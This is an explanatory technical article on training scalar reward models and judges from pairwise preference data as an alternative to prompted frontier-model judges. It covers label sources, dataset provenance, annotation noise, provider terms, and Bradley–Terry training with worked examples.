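# Training reward models and judges from pairwise preference data instead of relying on frontier LLM judges

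## Reward models, judges and the ways they depend on frontier models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on its own responses. They have the model respond to prompts, determine which responses are better, and adjust the model to make similar responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Grading its responses is simple when a program can check them, for example by verifying a sum or running code against tests, but much of what people ask for can't be checked this way.

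A preference pair records a choice between two responses by storing the prompt, both responses, and a label for the preferred one. For example, the prompt might ask for a short story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter. One response is 900 words long, has a clear plot, and ends with the keeper forgiving his brother. The other is 400 words long, never reveals what the letter contains, and ends as the keeper lights the lamp. No program can establish which is better, and readers will differ. But if 70 out of 100 readers choose the shorter story, a model can learn to predict that preference.

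A judge is a language model that grades or compares responses, either by prompting alone or after training for the job. A reward model is any model whose scores for responses serve as the training signal for a policy, so a judge becomes a reward model once a developer trains a policy on its scores. Developers often use a frontier model as the judge. This is one of the strongest general-purpose models available at the time, usually reached through a paid interface. The developer gives it instructions and two responses to compare, then uses its verdict. Developers can instead train a smaller model on thousands of preference pairs until it predicts which response was preferred well enough to replace the frontier model.

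Learned reward models came before prompted judges. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games by asking people which of two short clips of play looked better. OpenAI later applied the method to text, first to continue and summarize passages and then to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Prompted judges spread from 2023, when models such as GPT-4 became good enough to grade the open-ended answers of weaker ones. Developers soon began to train small judges on the judgments of large ones. PandaLM was trained on judgments from GPT-3.5 and JudgeLM on judgments from GPT-4.

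### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge reads the prompt and one story and returns a score. A pairwise judge reads two stories together and picks one. Pointwise scores are convenient because the developer can score each story once and compare its score with any other. With pairwise judging, the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of stories. Comparing every pair among eight stories takes 28 calls, or 56 if the developer runs each comparison in both orders to offset position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second.

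The extra calls in pairwise judging make the task easier. A pairwise judge only has to decide which differences between two stories matter, while a pointwise judge has to place one story on a scale with nothing to compare it to. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested two inexpensive commercial models both ways. GPT-4.1-Mini wrote a rubric, a list of criteria, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite applied it. Averaged over ten sets of test items, the combination scored 71.3% when it compared responses directly and 42.1% when it scored each response alone. The lower figure is worse than random guessing would score on most of these tests, which suggests that many pairs tied. If both stories meet six of eight criteria, the judge can't pick a winner, and a tie presumably counts as a miss. So the gap probably reflects coarse yes-or-no scoring as much as any inability to tell the responses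 apart.

A model trained on pairs of responses can still score each response separately. A scalar reward model, for example, is a language model with an added output layer that returns one number per response. It learns from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. Because the formula uses only the difference, a story's score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with another story's score for the same prompt, such as 5.

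### How a score changes the policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of three training methods that later sections refer to often. The developer collects example outputs and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. SFT doesn't require a judge, though a developer can use one to select the examples. Developers can also use SFT to train judges, with verdicts as the example outputs. SFT shows the model good outputs but no bad ones to avoid.

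Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy on bad outputs as well as good ones, in pairs. It raises the policy's probability of producing the better output in each pair relative to the worse one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The pairs train the policy directly, so DPO needs no separate reward model, but a judge can still supply the pairs. Jiang and colleagues score several candidate responses to each instruction with their trained evaluator, then train the policy on the highest-scoring response against the lowest-scoring one.

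Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from 2024, uses the judge throughout training. The policy generates several responses to one prompt, the judge scores them, and GRPO reinforces responses in proportion to how far they score above the group's average. If four lighthouse stories score 3, 5, 5 and 7, the average is 5, so the update makes the last story more likely and the first less likely, while the middle two have no effect. If all four score 5, the prompt provides no training signal, so ties matter for training as well as for tests. The policy then generates new stories, which the judge also has to score.

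### Where a frontier model can enter

Replacing a prompted frontier judge with a trained one removes less dependence on frontier models than it may seem to, because they can be used at five points.

| Point of entry | What the frontier model does | After a switch to a judge trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses | Produces one or both replies in a pair | Often remains |
| Labelling the pairs | Picks the preferred reply | Goes only if people, or some other signal, supply the labels |
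| Writing rationales or rubrics | Explains verdicts or lists criteria for the judge to learn from | Scalar reward models need neither; judges that write out their reasons often start from them |
| Judging during training | Scores each new output of the policy | Goes |
| Judging the final result | Compares the finished policy with its rivals | Often remains |

Training a judge on preference pairs is certain to reduce reliance on frontier models only for judging during training, where most of the calls are made. Whether it reduces reliance at other points depends on where the pairs came from and how the developer trained the judge.

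The evaluator of Jiang and colleagues is partly independent of frontier models. It uses two small models built on the open model Qwen-3-8B. One writes a rubric for each instruction, and the other checks a response against it. The reinforcement learning stage uses only preference pairs, but the short SFT warm-up before it used judge labels from GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model. Jiang and colleagues kept only the pairs in which GPT-5-mini's labels added up to a higher score for the chosen response. The evaluator therefore needs a single batch of outside labels instead of a call for every score, but the judge first learned to grade from that batch. The tests of the finished policy included AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks on which a strong language model normally picks the winner.

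*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to independence in its labels, which are human votes. Its pairs come from Code Arena, a public site where a user describes a website, two anonymous models each build it, and the user votes for one of the results. The reward model is scalar, so it needs no written reasons, and it was also tested against human votes. Language models still wrote every website in the data. The reward model also does best when it is given a recording of an agent trying out each website, and in two of the three recording methods studied, that agent was OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna. A developer who chose either of those methods would still be paying for a commercial model at every judgement. The third method, clicking at random among likely buttons and text boxes, needs no model.

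### Reasons to depend less on frontier models

Price is the most obvious reason to train a judge rather than call a frontier model. One pass of GRPO over 10,000 prompts with eight responses each requires 80,000 scores, or 560,000 calls if a pairwise judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt in both orders. A trained judge costs money to build, but after that the developer pays only for the hardware it runs on.

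Jiang and colleagues object that prompting frontier models for rubrics and verdicts makes rewards hard to control as well as expensive, and leaves the developer without a standalone reward model. If a provider updates the model behind an interface halfway through a project, scores from before and after the update no longer measure quite the same thing. The provider may also end access or change its prices. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, the company may end the agreement for convenience with 30 days' notice, and new prices can take effect 30 days after it posts them. A developer who holds a judge's weights can rerun the same judge years later.

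Confidentiality is a weaker reason to avoid frontier judges than it sounds, at least for paying customers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to have human reviewers read what developers send through its free tier, and to use it to improve its products. Google does neither for paid use, though it logs prompts and responses for a limited period to detect abuse. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the paid-tier protection for free use as well. Anthropic treats customer content as confidential and may not train on it. Still, some organizations are not allowed to send certain text to any outside company. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 barred customers from submitting protected health information unless they had signed a separate healthcare addendum. A hospital that grades summaries of patient records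 can run a judge on its own machines and avoid sending the records out.

Shared bias is the hardest to quantify of the reasons for training a judge instead of relying on a frontier model. Suppose a frontier judge scores tidy endings slightly higher. A policy trained on its scores will learn to write tidy endings, and if the same judge runs the final test, it will report an improvement even though no reader has assessed the outputs. A trained judge avoids this problem only if its labels come from another source. If the frontier model labelled the pairs, the trained judge will learn the same bias from them. A related problem, preference leakage, arises when a judge favours the outputs of models related to its own teacher.

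### What providers allow customers to train

The large providers all restrict what customers may train with their models, but none of the terms discussed here mentions judges or reward models by name. Anthropic says that customers own the outputs they generate, but it forbids them to use the service to train competing AI models without express approval. Google forbids customers to use its interface "to develop models that compete with the Services". OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data" if the customer did not distribute them or offer them commercially. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, a version dated January 1, 2026 has since replaced that agreement, so the exception may have changed.

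A scalar reward model is much like a classifier, since it takes in text and returns a number. If it counts as one, a company could have trained it on GPT verdicts under OpenAI's 2025 exception and used it in-house, but the exception would not have covered publishing the weights. A judge that writes out its reasoning is harder to count as a classifier. Developers also build reward models to train a policy, which is not the purpose of an ordinary classifier. If the policy is a general-purpose assistant, the verdicts have indirectly helped to develop a competing model.

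Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* does not settle whether customers may train a judge on Claude's verdicts. It first bars customers from using Anthropic's services to train or develop AI models without written permission, then allows them to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's own, such as those for sentiment analysis and content categorization. Its list of prohibited uses includes general-purpose chatbots and "Using Outputs as training targets for models". Taken literally, the second prohibition would cover any judge that learns from Claude's verdicts, even one with a narrow task.

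These restrictions are no reason to prefer a prompted frontier judge to a trained one, because a score that Claude or Gemini returns during a GRPO run helps train the policy just as a stored label does. Human labels don't completely solve the problem either, because a story that a frontier model wrote for a preference pair is also an output. A cautious developer of a general assistant would get written permission or take both the responses and the labels from other sources. The terms are much less of an obstacle for a company training, say, an in-house tool for sorting customer complaints.

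### Reasons to keep a frontier judge

A prompted judge works before anyone has collected preference pairs. Chi and colleagues, who built both prompted judges and reward models, say the main advantage of a prompted judge is access to frontier capabilities without a custom model, which many developers lack the data and computing power to train. They add that a reward model with enough data from the task at hand can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

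Chi and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 20,160 human votes about websites and tested it on 6,858 later votes. Given recordings of an agent using the sites, the model agreed with the voters 70.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for a prompted Gemini 3 Flash that was also given recordings. Training therefore improved agreement by about one percentage point and lowered running costs. They had chosen their prompted judges for cost-effectiveness, so a stronger, more expensive model might have closed the gap. But the test was fairly hard for the trained model, because the websites were newer and more advanced than any in its training data.

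A prompted judge is also easy to redirect. If an editor decides that too many stories feature a dead brother, the developer can add a sentence to the prompt, and the next verdict will reflect it. To make the same change to a scalar reward model, the developer has to collect new pairs in which the preferred story avoids the cliché, then retrain the model. Where criteria change every few weeks or differ between clients, this extra work can outweigh the reward model's savings per call.

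Judging also takes factual knowledge. A reader who knows the period will mark down a story set in an 1820s lighthouse if it describes a lamp that had not yet been invented. A frontier model is more likely to catch this error than a judge with eight or nine billion parameters. Preference pairs are a poor way to teach such knowledge, because few of them depend on the history of lamps and the label doesn't show which detail made a story lose.

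## Collecting and checking preference pairs

A judge trained on preference pairs learns to predict the choices of the people or models that labelled them. Developers get these choices from paid annotators, visitors to public comparison sites, ordinary user behaviour such as upvotes, and other language models. Large open datasets often mix several of these sources, and it can take some work to find out which ones.

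### Where the labels come from

Paid annotators follow instructions, so their labels measure quality as the instructions define it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs at NVIDIA. The prompts came from real chatbot users and the responses from 17 models whose licences allow commercial use. Three to five annotators graded each pair on a six-point scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and justified the grade in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model. For programming tasks, they also had to consider comments and coding style. A reward model trained only on the programming pairs scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark that tests only correctness and on which guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the score was low because the instructions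 led annotators to reward readable code.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, gets its labels from visitors' votes, as Code Arena does, but visitors can enter any prompt they like. The voter is the person who wanted the answer, which is an advantage over using hired annotators. But nobody checks whether voters read both responses or looked up doubtful facts, and the voters are self-selected.

Upvotes on Reddit or Stack Exchange are cheaper still, because people have already cast them. People also wrote most of the older posts, so these pairs can involve no language models at all. But the voters weren't comparing the two answers. An answer posted within the hour can get more votes than a better one posted the next day, which is one reason LitBench, a test of story judges covered in a later section, filters its Reddit pairs.

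The fourth option is to have a language model do the labelling. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. It rated the four together on separate criteria, and individually for overall quality. The labels are only as good as GPT-4's judgement. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 gets only 86.0% on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, well below the best reward models trained on human labels.

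*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model the same way on each of several dozen open datasets. The table shows one dataset for each kind of label. Its third column gives agreement with a separate set of Arena votes.

| Training data | Who chose | Arena votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | 65.5% | 68.2% |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Site visitors | 69.4% | 61.7% |
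| ELI5, a Reddit forum | Reddit voters | 58.7% | 64.7% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4% | 68.8% |

Models trained on Arena votes predicted Arena votes better than models trained on any other dataset, but did poorly on most other tests. The datasets differ in size, subject and who labelled them, so the gaps can't be attributed to the labels alone. The last column probably also favours UltraFeedback, because most of the benchmarks use labels from language models or automatic checks.

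A developer who wants machine labels may not need a proprietary model. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared five language models as labellers of responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, training a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The policies' average benchmark scores were 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o, 57.2 with labels from Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B. Both Llama models have downloadable weights. The larger one was still among the strongest models of 2024, so using it reduces reliance on a provider more than reliance on frontier models.

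### Tracing who wrote and who chose

Before relying on a dataset as a source of human preferences, a developer can trace it in four steps:

1. Split the collection into its original datasets, and find the paper or data card that first released each one.
2. For each dataset, note who wrote the prompts, who wrote the two responses and who chose between them.
3. If a reward model chose, find out who labelled its training data.
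4. List every filter applied since. A model that throws out pairs whose labels it disagrees with is in effect a second labeller.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists which of 16 earlier benchmarks and datasets have human labels and which have synthetic ones. Mixed collections still need to be checked in full.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs from six public sources to train models that write and apply rubrics. Its method description refers to the labels as human preference labels, but the original papers for those sources describe them differently.

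| Source | Who wrote the responses | Who or what chose |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | A pool of open and proprietary models | GPT-4 |
| Magpie | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| Skywork-Preference | Mostly Llama 3.1 models | ArmoRM (73%), people (17%), GPT-4 (10%) |
| Synthetic-IF | A pool of open and proprietary models | Code that checks each constraint |
| MegaScience and Medical-o1 | Small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models | Two open reward models |

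No person chose between the responses in Synthetic-IF, although Liu, Xu and colleagues call it a collection of human preference judgments and cite *Tulu 3* for it. *Tulu 3* describes its instruction-following pairs as synthetic. GPT-4o rated the responses in some pairs. For others, it rewrote the prompt to relax one requirement, so that a response to the easier prompt could serve as the rejected response to the original. Liu, Xu and colleagues then relabelled the pairs with code, choosing responses that met every constraint.

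The OpenRubrics description of Skywork-Preference mentions two components, HelpSteer2, which people labelled, and OffsetBias, which GPT-4 labelled. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) reports that the collection has 81,973 pairs, including 59,539 from Magpie that ArmoRM labelled. ArmoRM learned from about 700,000 pairs, and more than half of their labels came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So the Magpie pairs, which make up most of Skywork-Preference, carry GPT judgments indirectly, through ArmoRM.

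Liu, Xu and colleagues then filtered the pairs. GPT-4.1-Mini wrote a rubric for each prompt after seeing which response had won, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged the responses using that rubric. They kept a pair only if Gemini's verdict matched the label. This presumably removes many bad labels, but it also removes any human choice that a small commercial model can't reproduce, such as an unusual but sincere preference.

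All this affects Jiang and colleagues' evaluator, because its reinforcement learning stage uses the general-domain preference pairs from OpenRubrics. No outside model labels anything during that stage because GPT-4 and others had already labeled the pairs.

### Curating 40 million pairs

OpenRubrics labelled its science and medical pairs with two reward models, one of which was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. To make that model's training data, Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and removed exact duplicates. They then curated the rest in two stages, only the first of which involved people.

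The first stage started from 80,000 pairs. Language models described each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need, and wrote a guideline for judging it. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked this output and decided which response was better. They could use search engines and frontier models but had to make the final decision themselves. These human-verified pairs became the "gold" set, and pairs labelled by language models became the "silver" set.

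The team then repeated a cycle eight times:

- They trained a scalar reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, the reward model's two scores gave a probability, p, that the correct response was better.
- They used its mistakes to find new pairs. If p was 0.5 or lower, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up. A gold pair with p = 0.6 therefore brought in four new pairs, and one with p = 0.95 brought in one.
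- Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model judged a pair several times, and the team combined the answers first within each model and then across models.
- Annotators verified more pairs, which joined the gold set.

This produced just under a million pairs. The human annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 decisions a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

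In the second stage, Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone. They kept a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agreed with this gold model and also with either the main reward model or the language-model judges. Where the main reward model disagreed with a label, language models judged the pair again, using gold examples as a guide. In all, they kept 26 million pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels on the pairs the two reward models kept, and with 92% of the reversals, where the models favored the opposite of the original label.

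### What the curation added

Adding more preference pairs helped very little unless they were curated. In tests on an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data gave almost no improvement. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Eight rounds of collecting uncurated pairs brought the average benchmark score to 72.2. Filtering the same pairs with language models and a reward model, but no human guidance, brought it to 74.2. Filtering with human guidance brought it to 79.0, and reversing the labels of the rejected pairs raised that to 83.0.

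Liu and colleagues also varied what the annotators had to work with, and human labels helped more when annotators had more information and tools. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, which may not be a real improvement because the three batches of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before curation. Adding the machine-written descriptions raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and frontier models raised it to 3.2. In a related experiment, labels from language models alone added 0.1 points.

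Annotation worked when people had frontier models to consult. Some of the benefit is surely real, because someone who can run the code or look up the fact will label more accurately. But some may be an artifact of the benchmarks, since annotators who consult a language model will tend to agree with tests that language models helped to label.

Language models are therefore still used in almost every part of the pipeline. More than 99% of the 40 million pairs contain a prompt or response written by one. Language models also wrote the guidelines, helped the annotators, labelled the silver set and settled disputes in the second stage. By the end, the labelling models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Developers can use the finished reward model without calling any of these models, but the reward model would have been much worse without them.

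The method also favours questions with clear answers. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The team estimates that about three quarters of the pairs are objective, and only 4% involve creative writing. The 26 million pairs are therefore less useful for training a judge to grade stories than the total suggests.

### How wrong labels cap agreement

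Wrong labels in a test set lower the score of every judge, including a perfect one. Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability a, and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the judge. The judge matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because there are only two responses to choose from. So:

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

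If the judge is right 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are wrong, measured agreement is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A perfect judge would score only 0.75, so 0.70 is close to the best possible score.

Noise also shrinks the measured differences between judges, by a factor of 1 − 2e. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a ten-point gap in true accuracy becomes a five-point gap on the test, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many pairs. In the previous section, a trained model matched 70.2% of votes about websites and a prompted Gemini 3 Flash matched 69.1%. If a quarter of those votes were mistakes, the true accuracies would be about 90% and 88%. These estimates are sensitive to the real error rate, which nobody knows.

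Having more than one annotator label the same pairs gives an estimate of their error rate, e. If two annotators each err independently on a quarter of pairs, they will agree on 62.5% of them, so agreement at that level suggests e is about 0.25. Taking the majority label from three such annotators cuts the error rate to about 16%, which raises the ceiling on accuracy measured against the labels from 75% to about 84%.

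The formula fails when the judge and the labels make the same mistakes. If annotators tend to pick the longer response, a judge trained on their choices will learn to do the same, and can then score above the formula's ceiling on a test they labelled. The same can happen when a judge is both trained and tested on GPT-4's labels. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect shared mistakes.

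### Carelessness and taste

A label that differs from the majority is not always an error, though it has counted as one so far. In the first section's example, 70 of 100 readers preferred the shorter lighthouse story, and the other 30 were not mistaken. If a test records one random reader's preference, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will score only 70% on pairs like this, the same as the judge with noisy labels above.

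Extra annotators help cancel out carelessness but not differences in taste, which a majority label hides. The label records that the shorter story won and omits the 30 readers who liked the forgiven brother, so it is better to keep the individual votes. Asking the same people again some weeks later also helps distinguish carelessness from taste, because careless annotators will often contradict themselves and people with a settled taste mostly won't.

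Published agreement figures can also hide disagreement among annotators. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect, and the weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. But they calculated it after keeping only the three grades per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. The figure shows that the cleaned dataset is consistent, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the annotators agreed before this filtering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have disagreed on a dropped pair because one of them missed something or because the task was too subjective.

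Asking about separate criteria recovers some of the information that a single label loses. Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators compare 2,205 pairs on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety as well as overall quality. In 10.2% of the pairs, each response won on at least one criterion, so the overall winner depends on which criteria matter most to the reader. Liu and colleagues noticed in early experiments that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Stating the intended preference alongside each pair seemed to help, though they didn't study this closely enough to give figures.

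### Ties

Sometimes neither response is better. In the comparisons that Mikhailov and colleagues collected, annotators called a tie on 13.8% of pairs for overall quality, 72.4% for truthfulness and 94.6% for safety. If those annotators had had to pick an overall winner for every pair, a perfect judge would have matched their choices on about half of the tied pairs by chance, and so agreed with them on 93% of all pairs at best.

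How often annotators call a tie also depends on who they are and what instructions they were given. When judging naturalness, they called a tie in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of French ones. The French responses are very unlikely to have been that much more alike, so the annotators were probably using the tie option differently.

HelpSteer3 did not let annotators rate two valid responses as equal, so ties arise when slight preferences in opposite directions average out to zero. Wang and colleagues released these pairs but left them out when training reward models. Excluding them is reasonable for learning to rank, but the model then gets no examples of responses that deserve the same score. A developer who plans to use the scores in GRPO, where small differences within a group affect the update, has some reason to keep the ties, at least for testing.

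### Splitting by prompt

The test pairs should come from prompts that are not in the judge's training data. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which make six possible pairs. If a developer splits the pairs at random, the same response can appear in both halves, and the judge can score well by memorizing which responses won in training. Putting every pair from a prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

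Extra pairs from the same prompts add little to training. In a *Tulu 3* experiment, expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs without adding prompts left the resulting policy's average performance about the same. Adding new prompts improved it.

Merged collections also need to be checked for duplicates, because two sources can contain the same data. OpenRubrics takes pairs from Magpie directly and lists Skywork-Preference, which is mostly Magpie, as a separate source. Prompts from public benchmarks can also end up in the data. Liu and colleagues removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. They then checked the removed pairs by hand and restored the false alarms, such as matches on stock phrases, which made up about 23% of them.

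## Training a model that gives each response a score

To train a scalar reward model, a developer needs preference pairs, a language model with downloadable weights, and a formula that converts scores into probabilities. Training never calls a frontier model, so the developer depends on one only if it helped produce the pairs. The method has two main weaknesses. A single number per response can't represent every pattern of preference, and the model usually needs thousands of pairs to learn how to score responses.

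### From scores to a loss

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use an equivalent formula. Each response has a score r, and the odds of preferring A to B are e^(r_A) to e^(r_B). As a probability, this is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) leaves only the difference between the scores:

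P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimize. Each pair contributes:

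loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the shorter lighthouse story is labeled as preferred, and the model scores it 1.2 and the longer one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Its gradient with respect to the difference is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31, so training increases the difference. If the longer story had been labeled as preferred, the loss would be 1.17 and the gradient would be 0.69, so training would reduce the difference.

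The size of the pull equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have little effect, while pairs that it gets badly wrong have a large one, as do mislabelled pairs. *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this weighting matters for judges that write out their reasoning before scoring. Without it, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics, but by only three points on instruction following.

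### From a language model to a reward model

A language model converts each word or word fragment of a text into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Its output layer normally turns the hidden state into predictions of the next word. To build a reward model, the developer swaps that layer for a new one that returns a single number, then repeats these steps for each batch of pairs:

1. Run the prompt and the chosen response through the model as one text. The new layer converts the hidden state at the end of the text into r_chosen.
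2. Run the prompt and the rejected response through the same model separately to get r_rejected.
3. Calculate the loss for each pair and average it over the batch.
4. Adjust all the weights slightly to lower the loss, both in the new layer and in the language model beneath it.

The finished model scores a response in one pass, without writing anything. Because it never sees two responses together, it has no position bias.

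According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting. The loss never reaches zero, so even after the model ranks every training pair correctly, further training can lower the loss by widening the gaps between scores, which makes the model overconfident. Using several pairs from one prompt can also cause overfitting. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced up to 36 pairs. Shuffling those pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses.

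Even a large number of pairs doesn't guarantee a good model. Feng and colleagues trained scalar reward models from the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 as a baseline. One, trained on 20,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, chose correctly on 69.2% of new pairs. Another, trained on 14,407 pairs about following complex instructions, was correct on only 58.7%, not far above guessing.

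### Scores have no fixed zero

Adding 100 to both scores in the worked pair leaves the difference at 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the gradient stay the same. A developer could add 100 to every score for one prompt and subtract 50 from every score for another, and the model would fit the labels equally well. The labels compare only responses to the same prompt, so they contain no information about whether a lighthouse story that scores 1.2 is better than a cover letter that scores 0.9.

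This causes no trouble when the developer compares responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels any constant added to every score in the group, and picking the best and worst responses for DPO is also unaffected. Using a single cutoff for all prompts is riskier, because keeping every response that scores above 1.0 as an SFT example could include mediocre cover letters and leave out good stories. Keeping the top response to each prompt avoids this.

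Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling both scores in the worked pair widens the gap to 1.6 and raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. It recommends checking accuracy on held-out pairs, the model's effect on later training, and calibration, which is whether choices the model rates 70% likely occur about 70% of the time.

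### Cycles and opposed tastes

Scores put responses in a single order, but a group's preferences may not have one. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the readers split two to one.

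*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of example to show that no reward model can capture a cyclic group preference. Researchers have long disagreed about whether individuals have cyclic preferences, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, but a group can have them even if none of its members do.

The formula can also fail when the order is consistent. Suppose 70% of readers prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry then predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, no scores fit all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for whether scores can fit the data perfectly, which is that the log-odds must add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Developers fit the model even when their data fail this test, and the resulting scores can reverse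 the ranking that labellers would have given after careful thought. Data that pass the test can still contain bad labels. If inattentive labellers consistently favour a familiar format, for example, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly.

A model can represent cycles by giving each response several numbers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an even number of values per response. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds of preferring A to B are x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B. If y is the same for every response, this reduces to Bradley–Terry. If the three stories sit at equal distances around a circle, each one is predicted to beat the next, which reproduces the cycle.

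The model still needs only one pass per response. It predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly in a test where Bradley–Terry did no better than chance, and it also outperformed Bradley–Terry on RewardBench. But Zhang and colleagues built the cyclic test themselves, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data. A cycle has no best response, so the developer must decide what the policy should aim for. One option is to train a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

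Opposed tastes are probably a more common problem than cycles. Suppose half of the readers strongly prefer the short story and the other half strongly prefer the long one. A scalar reward model gives the two stories equal scores, as it would if no reader had a preference. With a 70–30 split, the short story scores 0.85 higher, and training pushes the policy towards short stories for everyone. The model assumes that preferences don't depend on who is labelling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the assumptions that real data often violate. If the developer recorded who cast each vote, training a separate model for each group can recover the difference, but each model then has fewer pairs to learn from.

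### Ties and strength of preference

The basic loss requires a winner, so developers often drop tied pairs. They can keep them by counting a tie as half a win for each response, which makes the loss smallest when the scores are equal. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for generated video, instead uses a version of Bradley–Terry that gives ties their own probability. This kept the scores of tied videos close together, whereas the standard loss often left large gaps between them.

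Annotators often record how much better one response is, but most developers keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Others have changed the loss in one of three ways to use this information. The table applies each method to the worked pair, assuming the annotator rated the shorter story "better", one step below "significantly better".

| Method | Change for a "better" rating | Loss | Pull on the gap |
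|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | None | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Margin (Llama 2) | Subtract 2 from the gap | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Scaled loss (HelpSteer2) | Multiply the loss by 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Soft label | Treat the label as an 85% chance of winning | 0.49 | 0.16 |

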